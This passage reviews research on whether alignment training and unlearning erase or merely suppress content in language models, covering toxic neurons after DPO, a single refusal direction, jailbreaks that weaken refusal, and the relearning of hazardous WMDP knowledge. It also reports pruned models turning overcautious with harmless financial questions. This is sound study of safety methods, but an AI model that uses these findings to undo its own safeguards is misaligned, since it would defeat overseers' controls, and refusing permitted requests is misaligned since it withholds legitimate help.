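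Reproduction is the hardest of the three tests to pass, and published experiments have tried it only with text that training did not reject. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* applies a counterfactual test to whole passages of code. The researchers gave the model the surrounding code and had it fill in the missing passage. They counted an example as memorized if the model's completion nearly matched the original and the completion from a control model that had not trained on the example did not.

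Besides whole examples, the researchers tested invented file paths that looked like private information, such as a path containing a person's name. The reward model learned to give code with these paths a high score. A model fine-tuned directly on the same code reproduced the paths in half of its completions, but the model trained by reinforcement learning never did. This is a strong result for RLHF because the reward model favored the paths. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for moving away from its starting point, learned to write nothing but "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. It had learned a crude general feature from the reward rather than any particular text, since comments made up nearly half the lines in the data and all the whole examples had positive labels.

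Direct training on preferences gave much higher rates than RLHF. After identity preference optimization, a method closely related to DPO, two Gemma models reproduced 18.2% and 19.5% of the whole examples, compared with 0.9% for a different model after RLHF. But these examples also had positive labels. The file-path data included 1,503 negative examples, and the researchers did not test whether any model could reproduce their paths.

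In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat. Developers usually introduce these markers after pretraining, so the model tends to continue with text resembling its alignment data. The researchers generated a million samples, then used a model that compares meaning instead of exact wording to find the closest match to each in the supervised fine-tuning data. Many samples were nearly the same as a training example, with different numbers or answer options. By a conservative estimate, matching by spelling would have missed at least nine tenths of them.

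OLMo 2 was also trained with DPO on 378,000 samples, but Barbero and colleagues did not search for those samples. The fine-tuning examples they recovered came from data the model was trained to imitate.

In their second experiment, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This is more surprising because reinforcement learning rewards answers, and the questions are only prompts. Evidently a model can recite text that no reward directly favored. The questions might have been in the pretraining data. Many did become more likely during reinforcement learning, with some probabilities rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. But without similar unseen questions for comparison, this could partly reflect a greater tendency to write mathematics problems. Either way, the questions were not rejected responses, and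 no update was meant to make them less likely.

A model that recognizes a text won't necessarily produce it, even if training rewarded that text. Atmakuru and Goyal found that after a second epoch of training, models still tended to pick their own rewarded false statements from a list. They caution that this doesn't mean a model would produce such a statement when answering freely.

An attacker who can recognize a text the model was trained against might still be able to reproduce it by building it piece by piece. Testing every possible eight-letter password would take 209 billion comparisons. But if each correct letter had an abnormally low probability given the correct letters before it, the attacker could find the password in eight steps of 26 comparisons. In the earlier example, where the password's log-probability fell from −26 to −46, each letter's probability would drop from 3.8% to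 about 0.3% on average, which would be easy to spot.

In practice, the trace is probably much fainter. Feng and colleagues' 0.76 for rejected answers combines evidence from all the tokens in a response, and a single letter would carry only a small part of that evidence. The attacker would also need the text leading up to the password, and the drop might be mostly in those opening words. None of these studies included such a search, so they don't show whether the trace of a rejected response is ever strong enough to reconstruct the response.

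## What studies of model internals find after alignment

The tests described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also examine the computation in between. Some compared the same model before and after DPO and found that the neurons that promote toxic words were almost unchanged. Later work corrects their account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but still suggests that the model keeps the ability to produce toxic text. It also gives a reason for caution, because a model can represent harmful content without being able to write it.

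### Value vectors, probes and patching

As a language model processes text, it keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, this vector is the hidden embedding from which the model computes the logits. Part of what each layer adds comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of neurons. Given a residual stream h, the MLP adds

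MLP(h) = Σ_i a_i · v_i, with a_i = f(k_i·h)

Each neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, both stored in the weights. The function f is close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones, so the neuron's activation, a_i, is high when h points in roughly the same direction as the key vector. The neuron adds its value vector, multiplied by the activation, to the layer's output.

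A neuron's direct effect on the logit of token z is roughly a_i · (W_z·v_i), where a_i is the neuron's activation, v_i is its value vector, and W_z is the token's unembedding. Researchers can therefore interpret a value vector by listing the tokens with the largest W_z·v_i. If the list includes "idiots" and "stupid", the neuron makes insults more likely whenever its activation is positive. Training could stop this by changing the value vector (a kind of removal) or by keeping the activation low (suppression).

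A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. A toxicity probe, for example, learns a direction w whose dot product with an internal vector h tends to be higher for toxic text than for other text. A probe's accuracy shows whether the information can be read from the vectors, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test that with activation patching, in which they replace some activations in one model with values recorded from another and see how the output changes.

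### Toxic vectors before and after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these tools on GPT-2-medium and Llama-2-7B. They trained a toxicity probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 MLP value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many had a recognizable theme. One promoted words like "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", while others promoted swear words.

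To check whether these directions affect the output, the researchers gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text and used an automated tool to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. Subtracting the probe direction from the last layer lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single toxic value vector lowered it to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then built 24,576 preference pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen response was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected response was one they had steered toward toxicity with the probe. The pairs therefore test an ability the model already had rather than negative knowledge. Training stopped improving the model after about 6,700 pairs.

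Lee and colleagues found that DPO more than halved the toxicity of both models but hardly changed their weights. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but their neurons were less active.

In GPT-2, the residual stream had shifted away from the toxic neurons' key vectors because of tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because their neurons were mostly inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of what it adds. Llama-2 has a different kind of MLP, in which a gate helps control each neuron. In that model, DPO lowered the output of the toxic neurons' gates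 and did not produce the shift found in GPT-2.

Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by making fewer than ten neurons in each model more active again, without further training. This is the expected result if DPO had only made the toxic neurons less active.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | After reactivating toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.453 | 0.208 | 0.458 |
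| Llama-2-7B | 0.359 | 0.138 | 0.217 or 0.244, depending on the method |

GPT-2 became as toxic as before, and its perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse. Llama-2 regained only a third to a half of the toxicity it had lost.

Amplifying neurons that promote insults made the model write toxic text without showing it any, which is better evidence of suppression than the similarity of the weights. Similar weights don't guarantee similar abilities, because tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in behavior, as they did here. But amplifying such neurons would probably make almost any model more insulting. The result shows that the neurons still work, but doesn't establish that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by making them less active.

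### Why a few toxic neurons are not the whole explanation

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation with activation patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They trained four models with DPO on the same pairs. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these activations, the patch should have produced most of DPO's effect.

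| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The scores for GPT-2 differ from those of Lee and colleagues partly because Yang and colleagues used a different tool to measure toxicity. Yang and colleagues say that toxic neurons make up under 0.05% of all MLP neurons, but the 256 neurons in the table make up between 0.06% and 0.26% of each model's MLP neurons. The 0.05% figure roughly fits only a stricter set of 3 to 59 neurons per model, whose value vectors promote recognizably toxic words. This stricter set accounted for even less of the reduction in toxicity, between 0.4% and 20%.

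The rest of the reduction came from small changes throughout the network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons added less in the toxic direction than before and the others added more, but the total fell. Lowering a neuron's activation reduces toxicity if its value vector points partly in the toxic direction, even if the activation was already negative, and raising the activation reduces toxicity if the vector points the other way. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before DPO. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations, which make up 7% of the toxicity-reducing neurons in GPT-2.

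Patching all four groups lowered toxicity further than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in the other two models. This is partly expected, because the four groups contain over half of all MLP neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected them for having changed in the helpful direction. A second experiment is more convincing because it used no data recorded after DPO. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, up or down according to the direction of each value vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the quality of ordinary text declined slightly.

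The conclusion that the ability survives still holds. The value vectors were again almost the same after DPO, and if a 1% adjustment can hide most of a model's toxicity, there is little reason to think DPO had to delete anything. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest, without testing this, that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. A change spread over so many neurons might be harder to undo by adjusting a few, which may be why Llama-2 recovered only part of its toxicity.

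### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Developers also train assistants to refuse dangerous requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. This direction is the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the activations made chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. As in the toxicity experiments, once the suppression was gone, the models could still produce the content they were trained to withhold.

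Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the model represents harmfulness separately from this direction. They compared a model's internal vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, when it answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the vectors for these mistakes grouped with those for other instructions of the same harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt they grouped with those for instructions that got the same response.

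To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful instruction therefore called for an agreeable word, reversing the usual link between harm and refusal. Pushing the model's internal vectors in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So the refusal direction can make a model decline a request without changing whether the model classifies it as harmful.

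The separation helps explain why some jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. A detector built on the harmfulness signal in a Qwen2 model caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) found both signals in five model families, but also that some kinds of jailbreak suppress the harmfulness signal instead.

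*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found the same problem with harmless prompts. The model's internal representations of the harmless prompts it wrongly refused lay among those of the prompts it answered. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the signal stayed about as high as in well-aligned models for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

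Together, these results suggest that refusal is a separate step that uses the model's judgment of harm and can fail while that judgment remains. A model that no longer writes insults to Dana may still represent them as insults, and it probably needs to in order to keep refusing them.

### Toxic pretraining data can make alignment easier

If alignment works by using a model's representation of toxicity, a better representation might make it work better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models at each level.

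They hypothesized that a model trained on little toxic text has to represent toxicity with directions it also uses for other things, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs unrelated abilities. In a very small artificial model, features that appeared more often in training had more distinct directions. In OLMo, probes on the attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between tokens, classified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average after training with 25% toxic data than after training on clean data alone. Probes on more of the heads also reached high accuracy.

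The effect on later detoxification was much larger. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. Steering shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
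| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before any treatment, the model pretrained with toxic data was more toxic than the model pretrained on clean data alone, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. The DPO result is the most relevant here because Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which doesn't focus on toxicity. Strong steering made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25, but weak steering hardly changed the perplexity. The benefit of steering peaked at around 10% toxic data, though this figure may not hold for larger models.

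A low rate of toxic output thus does not show that a model has learned little about toxicity. Steering made automated attacks less successful but did not stop them all. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of harmful requests against the model with toxic pretraining and 46% against its clean counterpart. Without steering, they succeeded on at least 80% against both models.

Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data can reduce a model's ability to generate it before alignment begins. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out about 9% of a large text collection lowered a model's combined score for generating toxic text by about 18%, but lowered its score for identifying toxic text by only about 1%.

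### From "still represented" to "still usable"

When a probe finds toxicity represented in an aligned assistant, the assistant might still be able to write insults, or it might only recognize them. A probe would also easily find toxicity represented in a content filter that outputs only "toxic" or "not toxic", because any model that can recognize toxicity must represent it. Training can improve recognition without rewarding the production of toxic text. In the OLMo 1B experiment by Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, the model learned to represent toxicity better from toxic sentences that were excluded from the loss.

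A probe may not be detecting the intended concept. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal vectors of seven models. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used to train them. On two other collections of harmful requests, they caught at most 43%, and in one case none. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, usually with over 95% accuracy.

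Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests as harmful. Accuracy largely recovered when they reworded the harmless versions, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. The probes also reacted to single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

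A model may represent harm even if one probe fails to find that representation, since a different probe might find it. Zhao and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a probe score because changing the direction they identified changed the model's answer about harm. Lee and colleagues also went further than probing, showing that vectors they found with their probe could make a model write toxic text.

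Testing for new content would be even harder. If researchers gave an assistant the note containing "tqzvbrkm" and trained a probe to detect the password, the probe could succeed even on a model that had never seen the note during training, because the password is in the input. This test would also need such a model as a control, and none of these studies ran one.

It is safer to infer what a model represents from what it can do than the reverse. If the hidden embedding were the same after toxic and harmless text, the model's predictions would be the same too. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to Lee and colleagues' preference pairs in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They train a small classifier to tell from a token's internal vector whether the token came from a chosen or rejected response, while training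 the model to make this impossible. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions on chosen text close to the original ones. On prompts from the same dataset, a small GPT-2 model scored 0.096 for toxicity after this training and 0.151 after DPO. The method also changed the toxicity-related neurons more deeply than DPO did. But a model that can't distinguish insults from polite remarks internally would also be worse at flagging insults in someone else's draft.

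In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight in three aligned models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, contributed to harmful answers and to harmless tasks. They then set to zero the weights that mattered for harmful answers but not for harmless tasks, at most about one in 100,000. The models wrote far less harmful content, even under attacks that stopped them from refusing. Removing other weights of similar size did not have this effect.

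The altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. They often refused to do so at first, but they largely retained the ability when researchers supplied the opening words of an answer. Recognizing harmful content and producing it therefore depend on partly different weights, and a probe can succeed on a model that has lost much of its ability to write harmful answers. The separation wasn't perfect, since the models also became too cautious with some harmless requests, such as questions about financial advice.

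Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment on successive versions of Olmo 3, and the results suggest that alignment changes more than whether a model refuses. Before DPO, removing the weights worked mostly by making the model refuse, and the effect disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onward, removing the weights reduced harmful answers even without refusal. Preference training seems to have concentrated part of the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights, although the comparison can't fully separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training. Even after these weights were removed, a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so much of the underlying knowledge must have been stored elsewhere in the model.

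## What unlearning experiments show about suppression and removal

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as someone's private details or a dangerous technical text. Training a new model without the data would achieve this but is expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model. Unlearning experiments are a stronger test of whether training can remove content than preference training is, because researchers target the exact content they want removed. If the content survives unlearning, ordinary preference training has probably left similar content in place too.

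### Negative preference optimization, gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse. Each step lowers the log-probability of a text in the forget set, the data the model is supposed to forget. Steps keep the same weight no matter how unlikely the text has become, so training can continue until it damages everything else the model does.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, weakens the push as training succeeds. Its loss is the DPO loss without the chosen response:

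loss = −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) )

Here r is the text to forget, and the factor 2/β only rescales the loss. If s is the log-ratio of r, the gradient is

∇loss = 2σ(βs) · ∇log π(r|x)

At the start, s is 0 and the weight 2σ(βs) is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight drops to 0.24 when s reaches −20 and to 0.013 at −50. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) point out in *BLADE* that NPO slows down but never stops. Their loss stops pushing on a token once the model is uncertain enough about what comes next.

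NPO does not specify what the model should write instead, but endpoint probing by Wang and colleagues showed that NPO steadily moves a model toward particular answers. Developers often add a second term to protect the model's performance on a retain set, the data it should still know.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the model's internal vectors instead of its output probabilities. Its loss has this form:

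loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

h is the internal vector at one layer for a token of forget or retain text, and h₀ is the same vector in the original model. The first term pushes the vectors for forget text toward u, a random direction fixed in advance, and c sets how far. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the vectors for retain text close to h₀.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the random vector as noise that floods the residual stream and obscures the model's access to the knowledge. They tested a variant that adds a vector to the original representation, and measured its effect on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Adding a random vector lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, which is about chance. Adding a vector associated with truthfulness lowered it to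 28.2% and also made the model more truthful on an unrelated test. Evidently the vector doesn't have to be related to biology or computer security to cause the forgetting. This suggests that the method works by interference, so the knowledge could still be in the weights.

### The relearning test and its main pitfall

A model that fails every question about the forget set may have lost the content or may only be suppressing it. A relearning test trains the model a little more to see whether it recovers the content faster than it could have learned it from scratch.

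The main pitfall in testing unlearning by retraining is that the new training data may teach the answers. Suppose an assistant has learned the random passwords of a hundred printers and a developer makes it unlearn them. If a researcher then trains it on the full list and it recites the passwords, it may have learned them again. If the researcher trains it on only 80 and it recites the other 20, those 20 must have stayed in the weights, because it could not have inferred them from the 80.

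Deeb and Roger (2024) built their evaluation on this idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on others that can't be guessed from the first group. Roger's password experiment used similar logic, since the held-out passwords could come only from earlier training. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model that had unlearned exam questions about business could answer them again after training on other subjects, such as chemistry.

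Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning tends to look more robust when researchers add the facts through extra fine-tuning than when the model learned them in pretraining. Experiments with invented facts, which are the easiest to control, may therefore overstate how much unlearning removes from an ordinary model.

### How much accuracy returns

In more recent tests, a small amount of training also restored most of the lost accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to the knowledge that WMDP tests. They then retrained most of the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, or about 60 updates. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the biology and security questions, which was 57.0% before unlearning. Guessing gives 25%. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU that scales the push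 to the size of the original internal vector.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 0.30 |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 0.16 |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0.00 |

Retraining restored all of the roughly 5 percentage points of accuracy that DPO had removed, 98% to 99% of what RMU and Adaptive-RMU had removed, and about 95% of what NPO had removed. DPO looks more robust than RMU in the last column because it had lowered accuracy so little before retraining.

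Retraining recovered nothing after gradient ascent because the model had lost the ability to answer questions of any kind. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions had dropped from 65.7% to 26.8%. Even a loss this broad is not reliable evidence that the knowledge was removed. In Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also reduced accuracy on both general-knowledge and WMDP questions to about the level of guessing, yet the same retraining recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on the WMDP questions.

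The 50 documents came from the forget set, so some may contain answers to test questions, but they probably taught the model few new ones. Three unlearning methods had hardly changed the model, and retraining those three versions on the same documents changed their accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. They had plenty of room to improve, since the original model got 30% of the biology questions and 56% of the security questions wrong on the 3,260-question test. If the documents had supplied many new answers, these versions should have improved too. However, they had already been exposed to the knowledge, so they don't show how quickly a model without it would have learned it.

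Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed each weight's influence on the model's predictions of the forget text. Models with larger changes tended to show more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 models. This is partly expected, because models that unlearning hardly changed had nothing to recover. But the result means a large internal change near the target content is not a sign that the content is gone.

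Testing a model by quantization, which stores the weights with less numerical precision, avoids the pitfall because rounding the weights cannot teach the model anything. Ataee and Triantafillou cite earlier work in which quantization restored supposedly unlearned knowledge, which must therefore still have been in the model.

### Benign relearning and sentence form

Benign relearning is the return of forgotten content after training on data that doesn't contain it. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, attributed it to shared subject matter, but Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR had compared datasets of different sizes after the same number of passes, so some models had received more updates than others. When they equalized the number of updates, text on the same subject as the forgotten content lost most of its advantage. In a test with unlearned facts about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler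 restored about as much as text about the books.

Yoon and colleagues suspected that sentence form mattered more. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on all of it. They made the model unlearn ten authors and then tried to bring back those authors' full names with two kinds of training data. The first consisted of other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, with answers. The second consisted of questions and answers about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. Only the first kind mentioned the forgotten names, and neither included a question that asked for them.

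| Retraining steps | Names recovered with the same authors | Names recovered with the same sentence form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

There were only about ten names, so the difference between 70% and 80% is probably a single name. The difference between the two columns is much too large to come from one name. It is also strong evidence that unlearning did not remove the names, because the training data that worked did not contain them and nobody could have guessed them exactly.

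Unlearning probably acted mostly on the phrasing of the answers. Every answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", so every example trained the model against those words, while only one or two trained it against any particular name. Yoon and colleagues compared the average loss on the common phrasing with that on the names, and the ratio between them rose steadily during unlearning. When they supplied the opening words of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time.

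The TOFU model had learned not to begin the answers that contained the forgotten names. Training it on other authors' names made that opening likely again, and the model then produced the forgotten names. The insulting note to Dana could return in the same way if DPO mostly lowered the probability of its opening words.

Changing the forget set reduced the problem. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many ways so that they no longer shared a single form. Gradient ascent on this set affected the phrasing and the names about equally. After enough gradient ascent, neither supplying the opening words nor training on other authors' names produced any names. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the remaining authors, probably because it needed fewer unlearning steps.

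Yoon and colleagues ran a similar test on pretraining knowledge, using a review article about two enzymes. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn the text, then trained it on sentences from the article in which nonsense words replaced the answers to their test questions. After about 24 steps, the model answered the questions nearly as well as before unlearning. The test had only five questions, but the model could hardly have learned the answers from the altered sentences, since those stated false ones.

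These results also show that a failed relearning test proves little. A researcher who had tried only the questions about the same authors would have recovered nothing in 47 steps and might have concluded that the names had been removed.

### Neurons that hide the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for the cause. For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributes to the probability of the correct answer:

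contribution = h · ∂P(answer)/∂h

Here h is the neuron's value, and the derivative measures how the probability of the answer changes when h increases. A positive contribution raises that probability and a negative one lowers it. If unlearning removes a fact, the positive contributions should shrink, but if it only suppresses the fact, they can stay the same while new negative contributions outweigh them.

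Yang and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models to unlearn facts about celebrities. In most cases, the negative contributions grew substantially more than the positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". Under gradient difference, a common method that combines gradient ascent with training on retain data, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens affect each other. This resembles the finding that DPO leaves toxic value vectors in place while other changes counteract them.

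They then retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, as Deeb and Roger had done. In another test, they retrained them on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to the facts. The table gives the highest accuracy Llama-3.2-3B reached on the forgotten questions during retraining, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 10% of the facts | 30% of the facts | Unrelated instructions |
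|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| DPO | 32% | 47% | 15% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% |

Every question had three options, and the test included only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so accuracy started at 0%. If retraining had only made the model guess at random, accuracy would have risen to about 33%, so only scores well above that indicate recovery. Gradient ascent and RMU therefore left much of the knowledge in place, and DPO probably left some. Neither the NPO scores nor any of the scores for unrelated instructions are evidence of recovery. Unrelated data did restore knowledge in one other case, when Qwen-2.5-3B reached 64% after gradient ascent.

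SSIUU, Yang and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty to the unlearning loss that keeps the negative contributions from growing, so training has to reduce the positive ones instead. Models trained with it recovered least in the table. On TOFU, they again recovered least after retraining on some of the forgotten facts, although part of the content returned. They had no such advantage after training on unrelated instructions.

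They also read the model's preference between the right answer and a random wrong one from its intermediate layers. A model without the knowledge would favor the right answer about half the time. After gradient difference, some layers favored it only about 20% of the time, so reversing the reading would have given the right answer about 80% of the time. After SSIUU, the rate was close to 50%. A score far below chance, like an abnormally low probability for "tqzvbrkm", is thus a sign that the model still holds the information.

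### A planted secret that returned in one step

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested removal in a transformer with about 810,000 parameters. They trained it on ordinary text with one secret sentence inserted many times, until it completed that sentence with probability 1.000. They then edited the attention head most responsible for the completion, which lowered the probability to 0.00013 or less, depending on the version of the edit. A linear probe could still separate the secret from a similar control with accuracy 1.000. When they trained the edited model on the secret, the completion recovered in a single step.

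The test has weaknesses, so this is not conclusive evidence that the secret was still there. Rupa and Andy trained the model on the secret itself and did not count how many steps a model that had never seen the secret would need. The step count is also coarse, since even the unedited model, which could already recite the secret, took two steps. The perfect probe score adds little, because with only one secret a probe can succeed by recognizing the secret's tokens. Rupa and Andy acknowledge this limit and ran a stronger version.

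In that version, the model memorized nine strings, and the probe had to classify a string that it had not trained on. To succeed, it needed a feature that memorized strings share. Editing the weights that stored the strings lowered recall from 0.978 to 0.00008, but the probe's score stayed at 1.000.

In another experiment, researchers trained the model to imitate a clean teacher, a network of the same design that had seen the same openings with a different random continuation each time. The teacher had never memorized the strings, so it served as a control. After this training, the model predicted text almost exactly like the teacher and no longer recited the strings. The probe still scored 0.922 on the model, compared with at most 0.661 on the teacher. A model can evidently learn to produce nearly the same outputs as one that never held the content and still differ from it internally.

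Rupa and Andy also trained the edited model from the first experiment on background text that did not include the secret. Over 50 steps, the probability of the secret never exceeded 0.0026. In a randomly initialized model, it stayed below 0.016. Suppression can therefore withstand training on unrelated data even when a single training step on the secret reverses it.

Below-chance scores pose the same problem for probes as for readings from intermediate layers. When Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M directly against the direction their probe used, a new probe at the last layer put every memorized string in the wrong class. Reversing the new probe's answers would make them all correct, so its 0% accuracy does not show complete erasure.

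A probe trained on text that Pythia-70M had memorized during pretraining could not recognize a secret that researchers had added by fine-tuning. The two kinds of memorized text apparently leave different traces, at least in a model this small. This is another reason to be careful with planted content, and it agrees with Deeb and Roger's warning about facts added by fine-tuning.

### Comparison with models that never learned the content

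The ideal unexposed control would be a model pretrained without the content. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, call this prohibitively expensive and instead compare different content in the same model. They used questions about Harry Potter, which the models knew, and about TOFU's invented authors, whom the models could not know. For each question, they measured how the model's internal vector changed when a paraphrase left out the identifying name. In all ten models tested, these changes pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and in scattered directions for the invented authors. After unlearning, hints were less effective at recovering the forgotten information from models whose changes were more scattered (correlation about −0.5). But the relationship varied with the recovery method, so scattered changes alone do not establish removal.

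For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a pretraining collection and trained several control models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then fine-tuned these models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models modified after pretraining with existing methods. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

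For comparison, about 60 updates on 50 documents restored nearly all the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost through RMU. The models, data and training settings differ too much for an exact ratio, but a model that has only suppressed the material clearly needs far less training to recover it than a model needs to learn it for the first time.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on filtered data could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering requires developers to decide before pretraining what the model should never learn. This is feasible for a specialized topic, but much less so for insults or dishonesty, which occur throughout ordinary text. Even where filtering is feasible, it may make later alignment harder, since Li and colleagues found that a model pretrained on some toxic text was easier to detoxify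 than one pretrained on clean text.

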